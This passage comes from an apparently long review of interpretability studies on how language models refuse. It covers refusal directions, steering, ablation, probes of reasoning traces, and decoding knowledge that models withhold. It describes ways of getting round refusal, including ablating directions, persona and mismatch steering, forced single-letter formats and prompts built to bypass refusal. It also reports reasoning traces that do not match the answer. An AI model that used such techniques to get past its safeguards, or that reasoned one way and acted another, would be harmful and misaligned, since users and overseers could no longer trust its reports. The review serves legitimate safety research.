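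In the four models that Du and Hu studied most closely, about 48 percent of the responses to unanswerable questions pointed out the problem, for instance that a value is undefined, and 52 percent gave an answer anyway. None was a plain refusal such as "I cannot answer", so a search for refusal phrases would have missed even the responses that pointed out the problem.

### The case for a routing failure

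The direction for unanswerable questions is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction for harmful requests, with an average cosine of 0.087, which suggests that the mechanism behind safety refusals doesn't pick up this signal. But that average was calculated after removing the 100 main directions. Without this step it was 0.240, and in Gemma 3 4B the cosine reached 0.78 on code questions. Du and Hu attribute most of the increase to topic and format, which affect both directions. This is plausible, but the model works with the full hidden state, so the two signals may be less separate in Gemma than the 0.087 average suggests.

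Du and Hu also tested whether the signal affects the output. A model answered some unanswerable questions it had correctly flagged when they subtracted the direction, and called some answerable questions invalid when they added it. In Mistral 7B, these changes were 33 to 44 percentage points more common than with a random direction. The effects on code questions were about as large in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-14B. On mathematics questions, steering Qwen3-14B had little effect until it was strong enough to garble the output.

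Steering changed how often the models said a question was invalid but hardly ever produced phrases such as "I cannot", so the direction does more than control refusal vocabulary.

The most direct test of a routing failure would strengthen the signal on questions that a model wrongly answers and check whether it stops answering them. Du and Hu ran a rougher version of this test on 16 models. Steering on unanswerable questions lowered the share of made-up answers by an average of 13 percentage points in mathematics and 9 in code. These figures probably overstate the effect, because they use the best steering strength for each model and were not compared with steering in a random direction.

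Another of their results suggests that how strongly a model encodes unanswerability also matters. They took the average hidden state for unanswerable questions that a model flagged and subtracted the average for those it answered. The difference had an average cosine of about 0.4 with the unanswerability direction. The positive value means that the questions the models answered had weaker readings along that direction on average. Some failures may come from a weak signal, and others from a strong signal that doesn't lead the model to decline.

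Assistant training doesn't seem to have caused the gap. In six base models, the signal was already present (average AUROC of about 0.98 on mathematics questions) and nearly perpendicular to the direction for harmful requests.

The routing account applies only to questions that break a formal rule. Du and Hu also tested questions whose answers were missing from an accompanying passage. The four models' responses almost never noted the missing answer, and adding the direction on answerable questions had a weaker effect.

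*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* seems to contradict the finding of near-perpendicular directions. In its six models, the direction for refusals from ignorance had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 with the direction for safety refusals, at the layer where they were most similar. That study kept only prompts that all six models had refused or answered as intended, so its directions reflect whether a model declines, while Du and Hu's direction reflects the lack of a valid answer, whether or not the model declines. Both results can be right if refusals share much of their mechanism and unanswerable questions don't reliably activate it.

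### Harmful requests that models recognise and answer

The same mismatch occurs with harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues' detector still flagged harmful prompts that the model accepted. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a reading on the harmful side at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer. In models that reason before they answer, this signal can also fall by the end of the reasoning.

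Researchers can also test recognition by asking the model separate questions about the harm in a request. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) did this with assistants that take both images and text. The assistants refused 50.2 percent of requests when they understood the harm and 24.4 percent when they didn't, so they still answered about half of the requests they understood to be harmful. But a correct answer to a separate question doesn't prove that the model had identified the harm while responding to the original request.

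A model's responses often don't show whether it detected a risk. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 124 pairs of requests, each with one risky request and one similar control. The model refused only the risky request in 22 pairs. In the other 102, it either complied with both requests (59 pairs) or refused both (43 pairs), so only its hidden states could show whether it distinguished them.

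Recognising what a statement means may not be enough either. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) found in *Question, Then Affirm* that restoring a harmful statement's meaning only partly restored a model's refusal signal.

### When the answer must be a single letter

The format of an answer can affect whether a model refuses, even when the subject stays the same. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They compared the original format, which required the model to answer with only a letter, with open versions of the same questions.

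Llama 3.1 8B refused in about 10 percent of its responses to the open questions, and Qwen3-8B in about 1 percent. When the questions were multiple-choice, both models almost always gave a letter. Llama did so even for questions it usually refused in open form, and it got these right about as often as the rest, so its refusals of the open questions didn't reflect a lack of knowledge. Refusals fell mostly because the models were required to give only a letter, rather than because they were shown answer options.

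To see how each response takes shape inside the model, Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, a method for estimating which token a model is heading towards at each layer. Normally, the output head reads only the final layer. A tuned lens adds a translator for each earlier layer $\ell$, which converts the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ into an estimate of the final one:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\!\left(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\right)\right)$$

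The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ make up the translator. $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's final normalisation step, $W_U$ is the output head, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers train the translator so that these probabilities match the model's actual output as closely as possible. If the lens gives the letter B a probability of 0.1 at layer 12 and 0.7 at layer 18, much of the computation that selects B happens between those layers.

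In Llama, which has 32 layers, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18. The probability of the refusal token, "I", stayed near zero at every layer, even for questions that Llama usually refused in open form. "I" began 99.5 percent of Llama's refusals and only 1.7 percent of its other responses. For open questions, its probability rose gradually from layer 11 to about layer 25, and rose more for those that Llama usually refused. Qwen showed a similar contrast, with the letter emerging between layers 22 and 25.

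The lens predicts the next word, so it can't show whether the hidden states still represent a question as dangerous. Epifantsev and colleagues also trained a separate lens for each format. Multiple-choice output is nearly always a letter, so the lens for that format may have learned to predict letters from weak evidence.

Readings on a refusal direction don't have this problem. At layer 11 of Llama, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine of about 0.12 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice format had a cosine of about 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The difference was much smaller in Qwen, which refused few questions.

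In Llama, the refusal signal largely disappears along with the refusal, so the wording and the signal agree. Llama may still represent the questions as harmful, but Epifantsev and colleagues didn't measure a separate harmfulness direction.

They also tested whether choosing a letter competes with refusing. Each layer's attention is split into parallel units called heads. When they disabled the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. This is evidence of competition, but a probability of 0.05 is far from a refusal. In Qwen, the refusal token did not return.

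These results matter for safety testing because a multiple-choice score can measure a model's knowledge without showing whether the model would refuse the same questions in conversation.

### Does a persona block refusal in the late layers?

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, argue that a model can compute a refusal and then fail to express it. They derived a "compliant persona" direction by comparing hidden states when the model was told to share information and when it was told to withhold it. Adding this direction at layer 20 cut the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4 to 1.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 69.0 to 31.9 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

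Fewer refusals didn't always mean more compliance. In Llama, 56.2 percent of the steered responses were neither refusals nor harmful, and Zhong and Li describe such responses as typically incoherent or off topic.

They conclude that the persona acts in the late layers, after the model has computed the refusal. Part of this follows from the experiment's design. They add the vector at layer 20, so it can only take effect from that layer onwards, and any refusal signal in the prompt's hidden states at earlier layers stays intact. To find out where a persona normally acts, they would need to add the vector at other layers too.

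Their main evidence comes from adding the persona vector at layer 20 and then removing its direction at different layers.

| Intervention | Refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Persona added, direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
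| Persona added, direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li emphasise the result at layer 20, where refusal in Llama returned almost to normal. But at that layer, the removal comes immediately after the addition. If $\hat v$ is the persona direction scaled to length one and $c$ is the amount added, then

$$(h + c\hat v) - \big[\hat v\cdot(h + c\hat v)\big]\hat v = h - (\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v$$

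The amount $c$ cancels out, so the later layers receive the original hidden state minus its natural persona component. Refusal therefore returns almost by construction. Removal at layer 18 fails because the vector hasn't been added yet.

At layer 20, refusal stayed close to its usual rate even without the natural persona component. This was also true in Qwen, where the usual rate of 69.0 percent left room for a change in either direction. These results therefore show no sign that the component normally affects refusal at that layer.

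The layer 22 result is better evidence for Zhong and Li's claim. By then, two more layers had processed the added vector and could have turned it into changes that removing the persona direction wouldn't undo. Yet removing that direction at layer 22 raised Llama's refusals to 85.9 percent, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6 percent, so most of the suppression still depended on the persona component. Removing it at layer 24 restored only about half of Llama's refusals, probably because the layers in between had already used the vector.

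In another test, Zhong and Li combined the persona vector with a refusal direction. In Llama, adding the refusal direction at layer 14 produced only 2.6 percent refusals, compared with 42.8 percent at layer 22. They take this as further evidence of a late block. However, they acknowledge that adding the direction early may have disrupted the responses in some other way. One judge classified 98.1 percent of the early-addition responses as unsafe, while another found almost no harmful information in them.

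The vector also may not represent a persona. Some of the instructions used to build it told the model to refuse, so it partly reflects the difference between complying and refusing. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it isn't just the reverse of that direction. But Joad and colleagues found that refusals for different reasons have different directions, and the persona vector may be the reverse of another refusal direction.

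### What "registers" can mean

The claim that a model registers a reason to refuse may mean that a researcher can decode the reason from the model's hidden states, that the model uses the reason, or that changing the internal signal is enough to change the output.

Decoding a signal from a model's hidden states is the easiest kind of evidence to produce and to misread, because a probe may be picking up the question's wording. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained probes on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. On one benchmark, the probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier that used only the words of each question reached 0.87. On real questions from Reddit users, half of which rested on a false assumption, the word classifier scored 0.59 and the probes scored 0.69 to 0.78. The hidden states contained information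 beyond the wording, but much less than the benchmark suggested.

A decodable signal can be useful even when the model doesn't act on it. When Wagner told a model to check the assumptions behind every question, it challenged true and false assumptions alike. When a probe instead decided which questions got this instruction, the share of correct challenges tripled.

Researchers can show that a model uses a signal by removing it and checking whether the behaviour changes. Du and Hu's subtraction test comes close to showing this, because it turned some responses that had flagged a problem into answers. However, they subtracted fixed amounts, which may have pushed the hidden states beyond their normal range. A model may also use a signal for something other than refusal, such as deciding whether to add a warning.

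A vector can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally rely on it for that. Zhong and Li's persona vector nearly eliminated refusals in Llama, but removing the natural component along the same direction left the refusal rate almost unchanged.

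## What changes when a model reasons before it answers?

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. Special tokens mark where the trace begins and ends, so an observer can compare it with both the answer and the hidden states. For example, a model might write "this looks like a scam, so I should decline" in its trace and then draft the requested email anyway.

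The reasoning and the answer can disagree in either direction. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses "leak" for cases where the reasoning contains unsafe material but the model then refuses, and "escape" for cases where the reasoning looks fairly harmless but the answer is unsafe. Leaks may be uncommon, since *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) finds that current models rarely explore unsafe reasoning, and that once the reasoning turns harmful, the answer tends to be harmful too.

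### How well the reasoning text predicts the answer

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether someone reading a model's reasoning trace can predict whether its answer will be safe. They used five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that developers had trained further on reasoning but not on safety. In one case, a model wrote that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gave harmful instructions.

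A linear probe on hidden states from the reasoning trace predicted whether the answer would be safe better than any method that used the text. On harmful prompts given to one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe detected safe answers with an F1 score of 69.1, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano using the text and 43.6 for a smaller text classifier trained for the task. Human readers also did worse than the probe on a test of 60 examples. Those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the trace.

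A sentence about refusing in a model's reasoning trace often makes no difference to the answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) had three language models label each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Depending on the model that wrote them, 15 to 34 percent of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. For each switch, they cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 answers from each version. Between 71 and 92 percent of switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. In about three-quarters of cases, at least 95 percent of the answers sampled from before the switch already had the same outcome as each other.

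When a switch had a significant effect, the effect was in the direction of the new sentences 87 to 98 percent of the time. "I should decline" is therefore weak evidence that the model will decline, but the reasoning text is sometimes relevant.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked an internal refusal signal token by token through the reasoning. Their probe gives a refusal score between 0 and 1 for the last-layer hidden state $h_j$ at token $j$:

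$$\text{score}_j = \sigma(w \cdot h_j + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. A sum of 2 inside the brackets gives a score of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

The probe was trained on 256 examples, drawn from refusals to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and ordinary answers to UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations. A response counted as a refusal if its first 32 tokens contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The model received each request with its reasoning trace and the template tokens that close the reasoning, and the probe used the hidden state at the last of these tokens. It classified more than 95 percent of held-out examples correctly.

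They then applied the probe at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score for harmful requests rose, levelled off at about the same height as in well-aligned models, and then dropped sharply at the closing template tokens. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Two of the models that showed it were small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the outputs of its larger model DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. Well-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

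When a model complies despite showing a refusal signal halfway through its reasoning, whether this counts as a mismatch depends on where a researcher measures the signal. The signal at that point conflicts with the answer, but at the last template token it is weak, which is consistent with the model complying.

Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse, but the plateau could be a response to harm, because harm and refusal always coincided in the probe's training data. At the closing tokens, the score is low for harmful requests that the model then answers, which suggests that it tracks refusal there. But the probe's training data included no hidden states from the middle of a trace, so the same score could mean something different mid-trace.

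The closing tokens are the same in every trace, so Yin and colleagues looked for attention heads that bring in information from earlier text and lower the refusal score. They passed each head's output through the probe and found a few that lowered it strongly. Disabling 3 percent of the heads cut the rate of harmful responses to below 10 percent. This is good evidence that those heads affect safety, but disabling a head changes its output at every token, so the improvement may not come from the closing tokens alone. They also count every response that isn't harmful as a refusal, and they set aside fake refusals and ambiguous answers.

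The content of the reasoning matters too. When the models' reasoning was cut short and they had to answer at once, their internal refusal signal dropped less and they refused more often.

They also used the cliff to choose training data, picking the 700 of 40,000 safety examples with the largest drop between the plateau and the final score. In DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, training on these 700 cut harmful responses on one benchmark from 32.0 to 5.0 percent, while training on the full set cut them to 2.5 percent. Their main comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much the selection helped.

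### How far a trace fixes the outcome

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) asked how much a model's answer depends on which reasoning trace it writes. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and added 500 borderline ones for this test. For each prompt, they sampled five traces, then five answers from each trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

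They compared the spread of scores across all 25 answers to a prompt with the spread among answers from the same trace. If two of the five traces always led to refusal and three always led to full compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.49 across all the answers but 0 among answers from any one trace.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, answers from one trace |
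|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models and nearly eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. Part of this drop would occur even if the trace had no influence. For example, if one of the 25 answers to a prompt scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is 0.20 across all the answers but averages only 0.08 within traces.

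This can't explain the clearest cases. Each model had some prompts where the standard deviation was close to 0.5 across all answers but close to 0 within each trace. The hidden states at the end of the prompt are the same every time, so they can't be why one trace leads to refusal and another to compliance. For these prompts, the outcome depends on the tokens the model samples while it reasons.

### The first sentence of the reasoning

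To find where in the trace this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of these prompts for each of two models, cut the traces after each sentence, and had the model write the rest ten times. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcomes gradually became more consistent during the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they became consistent early, often after a single sentence.

They then supplied different first sentences to the distilled Llama model and sampled 15 completions for each. They repeated this with the same sentences on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the average compliance scores for four of the sentences.

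| Request | How the reasoning opens | Distilled Llama | Distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Hoax website | "the user is asking me to create a hoax website" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hoax website | "I need to create a hoax website" | 0.60 | 1.00 |

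In most of the published examples, the models refuse when the first sentence of the reasoning trace mentions someone making a request, and tend to comply when it presents the task as the model's own. These sentences have an effect like that of refusal openers in ordinary chat models, although none of them contains refusal wording. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned the association from DeepSeek-R1, but they didn't test R1.

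### Ablating refusal in a reasoning model

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried ablating two refusal directions, one taken from the template tokens after the prompt and the other from the tokens of the reasoning trace. They tested each on 24 held-out prompts that all four models normally refused, and the better direction differed between models. For the distilled Llama model, ablating the trace direction gave an average compliance score of 0.89, the highest in the experiment, while ablating the prompt direction gave 0.29, the lowest. For the distilled Qwen model, the prompt direction worked better.

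Researchers conclude that ablation is less reliable in models that reason before answering than in models that don't. The weakness shows mainly on requests that the models refuse firmly. On the full held-out set of 487 prompts, ablating the trace direction still cut GPT-OSS-20B's refusals from 93.4 to 3.5 percent.

Ablation also had larger side effects. Scores on reasoning benchmarks typically fell by a relative 5 to 30 percent, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found almost no change on MMLU. The newer benchmarks include competition mathematics, where damage to a long trace is more likely to matter, so they aren't equivalent to MMLU. In GPT-OSS-20B, ablating the prompt direction left about 40 percent of generations unfinished, some of them stuck in loops.

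Some answers kept their refusal wording after ablation. When asked how to join an extremist group, the distilled Qwen model condemned such groups and recommended inclusive communities, then listed steps for joining one.

### Steering with and without the trace

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of steering from the effect of the reasoning trace. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refused and steered the model away from refusal under different conditions.

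| Reasoning trace | Steering | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original | Direction from the end of the prompt | 39% |
| Original | Direction from the end of the reasoning | 43% |
| None | Direction from the end of the prompt | 70% |
| New, written under steering | Direction from the end of the prompt | 94% |
| New, written under steering, then reused | None | 48% |

Steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals when the model had to keep its original trace, but nearly all of them when it could write a new trace under steering. After the researchers stopped steering, the new traces still led to compliance 48 percent of the time, so the text alone can reproduce much of the effect when the model rereads it. But the model refused about half the requests without steering, even though most of the traces had led to compliance under steering.

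Yang and colleagues take the rise from 39 to 70 percent as evidence that the original trace actively reinforces refusal. This is plausible, but they don't report how often the model complies with no trace and no steering. If it already answers some of these requests when it can't reason first, part of the rise comes from removing the trace.

Their experiments also show that stock phrases are a poor measure of refusal in this model. On 50 responses they labelled by hand, phrase matching caught 36 percent of refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84 percent. One reason may be that reasoning models often decline by discussing a request. When Yamaguchi and colleagues asked the same model about obtaining firearms illegally, it called the topic sensitive and wrote about law and safety. If the models Yin and colleagues studied behave similarly, their probe learned from the minority of refusals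 that use stock wording.

The classifier makes mistakes too, and some responses are hard to label. For example, Yang and colleagues present one response to a request for malware as compliance. It outlines several general methods, but it also says that such software is unethical and recommends studying computer security instead.

### Three vectors in GPT-OSS-120B

Most of these models have 7 to 32 billion parameters. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) examines GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought. The study identifies three separable directions in the residual stream:

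- a harmfulness vector, which captures how harmful the request appears before the model reasons about it
- a mismatch vector, which encodes whether the prompt and the chain of thought fit together
- a refusal vector of the usual kind.

The refusal vector separates its two groups of examples best, so it is the easiest to read, but it works poorly for controlling the model. Steering along it makes the model deliberate endlessly, which resembles the unfinished traces that Yamaguchi and colleagues got from GPT-OSS-20B. In both models, a refusal direction seems to be linked to the reasoning process, so a change in the refusal rate after steering may partly reflect damage to that process.

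Steering along the harmfulness vector changes behaviour smoothly, although strong steering reduces the model's abilities. The mismatch vector affects how much the reasoning influences the answer. Steering along it in one direction makes the model comply abruptly, while the opposite direction produces self-doubt and repeated rechecking. Combining this steering with a supplied, harmless-looking reasoning trace made the model comply with harmful requests that it had refused under either method alone.

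If this account is right, a third signal can limit the influence of a trace that leans towards compliance, so the trace may not change the answer. That could explain why the distilled Llama model refused about half the time when Yang and colleagues reused compliant traces. However, nobody has reported looking for a mismatch vector in that model.

### Before, during or after the reasoning?

Ri and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that refusal is largely settled before the reasoning starts. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, while the token itself predicted very little. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30 percent of prompts. No model both complied with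 fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones when reasoning was on.

A probe's success at the start of the trace is compatible with the evidence that traces matter. The probe can do well by separating prompts that a model usually refuses from prompts it usually answers. For a smaller group of prompts, the outcome varies between traces, and the reasoning determines it. The results for GPT-OSS-20B fit both findings. Its answers to a given prompt rarely varied much, and its gradual pattern comes from 32 prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues chose because the outcomes did vary.

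The outcome may be partly settled before the refusal cliff, even though the drop at the closing tokens is sharp. In one of the models that Chan and colleagues studied, the probe's F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end.

Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the hidden states of refused and answered requests were at each point in the trace. The gap was large at the start, shrank in the middle and grew again at the end. This seems to conflict with the high refusal scores that Yin and colleagues found in the middle. Both results could hold if harmful requests get high scores there whether or not the model will refuse them. The plateau would then mostly reflect the request. The measured gap may also shrink in the middle because traces within each group differ most there, since the measure divides the gap by that variation.

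The first-sentence effect and the cliff both appear in DeepSeek's distilled models, so distillation is an obvious possible cause. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate reasoning traces may learn to produce text that looks like deliberation without serving its function. But they compared an 8-billion-parameter distilled model with a 20-billion-parameter one that also had explicit safety training, so size or safety training could explain the difference. They found no record of safety training for the distilled DeepSeek models. Since 700 safety examples were enough to make those models much safer, the apparent lack of safety training may matter more than the distillation.

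## Do "can't", "don't know" and "sorry" mean what they say?

Taken literally, "I'm sorry, but I can't tell you that" means that the model is unable to answer and regrets this, and "I don't know" means that it lacks the information. Any of these statements can be false even when the model was right to refuse.

"Can't" is rarely a considered statement about ability. Li and colleagues coded the reasons given in 2,461 refusals. Ethics accounted for 70.2 percent and the model's own rules for 6.0 percent, while 23.0 percent gave no reason. Only 19 refusals (0.8 percent) cited a lack of ability, such as a missing tool. They counted a bare "I can't help with that" as giving no reason, because it doesn't explain what the model is unable to do.

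### Refused information that a probe can recover

A model that writes "I can't tell you" may still hold the information. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested this on three chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked for figures that chat models usually decline to give, such as the average IQ or rate of substance abuse of people in an occupation. The questions covered countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. The researchers used prompts designed to get around refusals to collect the number each model would give.

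They then showed the model a neutral sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the country, occupation or person, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. A linear probe predicted the number as $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state and the weights $w$ minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the number the model gave for item $i$. The second term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to memorise its training examples. The neutral sentence doesn't mention IQ or drugs, so an accurate prediction means the name alone evokes something related to the answer.

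For most questions about occupations, the probe's predictions for Gemma 2 9B correlated at around 0.7 with the model's answers, which means they accounted for about half of the variation in those answers. For some questions, the correlation exceeded 0.9. The probes were less accurate in the two smaller models, although many reached about 0.6. For the average IQ of countries, the correlation exceeded 0.8 across models. Predictions were much weaker for political figures and invented names. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the test data.

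Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on a base model's hidden states and answers, then applied them to the chat version. Some of these probes transferred, and for countries in particular they often did about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself. Assistant training seems to have left much of this information in place and mainly changed whether the model would state it.

### Decodable information and usable ability

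A probe can recover an answer that the model itself never computes. The hidden state for "surgeon" probably reflects pay, years of study and prestige, and a regression could combine these into an IQ estimate. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that using a simple linear probe makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The probes also predict the model's answers, which may not be facts. Many of the figures have no agreed true value. If a model writes that it can't give the average IQ of plumbers, the statement is true only in the sense that it has no reliable number, since it can still produce one.

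When the researchers read the hidden states during a prompt that used five worked examples to get around refusals, the correlations rose by more than 0.1 in nearly all cases. They note that the models may be making up answers in response to the prompt, but they later call the improvement small and favour the view that the answers were already present.

To find out whether the models use the decoded information, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them to compare pairs, for instance which of two occupations has more women. They turned up to 15,000 comparisons per question into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score $s$ such that

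$$P(i \text{ ranks above } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

If nurses score 2 and carpenters score 0, the model should choose nurses over carpenters 88 percent of the time. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7 with these scores, both for the share of women in an occupation and for their average IQ.

Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models actively use the information. However, they didn't change the hidden states to see whether the comparisons changed, so the probe and the comparisons could both reflect some other association. The comparisons also needed prompts that got around refusals, so they don't show that the information affects ordinary conversations. And because every answer was a number, the study doesn't show whether a model that writes "I can't write that program" could write it.

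### Answers that appear after steering

A correct answer is better evidence of knowledge than a successful probe. If a model answers correctly after an edit that contains no facts about the subject, it must already have had the facts. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, used such edits to study censorship, a term they apply to both safety refusals and political restrictions.

They began by scoring how strongly a model refuses each prompt $x$. They sampled several openings $s$, each a few tokens long, and calculated

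$$\text{refusal}(x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\, f(s)$$

The function $f(s)$ is 1 if the opening refuses, −1 if it complies and 0 if it is unclear. If refusing openings have a total probability of 0.6, complying ones 0.3 and unclear ones 0.1, the score is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Unlike a score that uses only the first token, this one can distinguish "I'm sorry" from "I'm happy to help".

The researchers used these scores to compute a vector that separates refusal from compliance in eight models of 1.8 to 8 billion parameters. Steering towards refusal raised the average probability of refusing harmless instructions from at most 0.03 to between 0.47 and 1.00. The models could follow these instructions before steering, and steering did not remove their knowledge of how to do so. A model can therefore use the usual words of refusal to decline a task that it is able to do.

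Cyberey and Evans also studied three models that DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On subjects that are politically sensitive in China, these models often left their reasoning trace empty.

| Model | Harmful prompts: refused | Harmful prompts: no reasoning | Sensitive prompts: refused | Sensitive prompts: no reasoning | Sensitive prompts: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6.6% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
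| Distilled Qwen 7B | 23.0% | 5.1% | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 25.7% | 2.9% | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |

Nearly every refusal of a sensitive prompt came without reasoning. In another 33 to 44 percent of cases, depending on the model, the response contained neither reasoning nor a refusal phrase. Cyberey and Evans found that these responses often followed the Chinese government's position.

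Cyberey and Evans then found a second vector, linked to skipping the reasoning, and steered the 7-billion-parameter model against it. The model's output then included an explanation of why the Tiananmen Square incident is a taboo subject, citing political suppression and government censorship. They conclude that the model had knowledge about topics it had originally refused to discuss. The conclusion is convincing in this example, because a vector for skipping the reasoning is unlikely to have supplied facts about Chinese history. But they give example outputs and don't measure how often the recovered answers are accurate.

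Their example about Taiwan is harder to interpret. Without steering, the model defended the One-China principle. With moderate steering it acknowledged that the question was complex, and with stronger steering it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. Because the position changed with the strength of the edit, and steering can create an opinion as well as uncover one, we can't tell which position, if any, the model held beforehand.

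In Kazei's results, steering Qwen3-1.7B away from refusal when the information was missing mostly produced wrong answers. If a model instead answers correctly once the refusal is gone, "can't" meant something closer to "won't". A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model really can't answer, because steering can also damage its performance.

### Unknown answers and forbidden ones

If "I don't know" reflects a real lack of information, a model's hidden states should differ between when it declines for that reason and when it declines for safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tests this with 213 matched sets of four prompts. In one example, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number.

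| Type of prompt | The model should decline | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The number of Zane Carter, a character in a novel | The number of the Library of Congress |
| Safety | The number of Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building | The number of the building's management office |

The researchers used Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that they had trained further, first to decline questions it couldn't answer and then to decline unsafe requests. For each type of refusal, they computed the difference-in-means vector between the refused prompts and their controls at every layer, which gave a knowledge direction and a safety direction.

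The two directions grew more alike through the first half of each network. Their cosine peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and halfway through the layers, and stayed high after that. The researchers then split each direction, scaled to length one, into a part shared by both and a part specific to its type. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. These figures aren't further evidence of overlap, because they follow from the cosine $c$:

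$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{specific} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

A cosine of 0.75, for example, gives 0.94 and 0.35.

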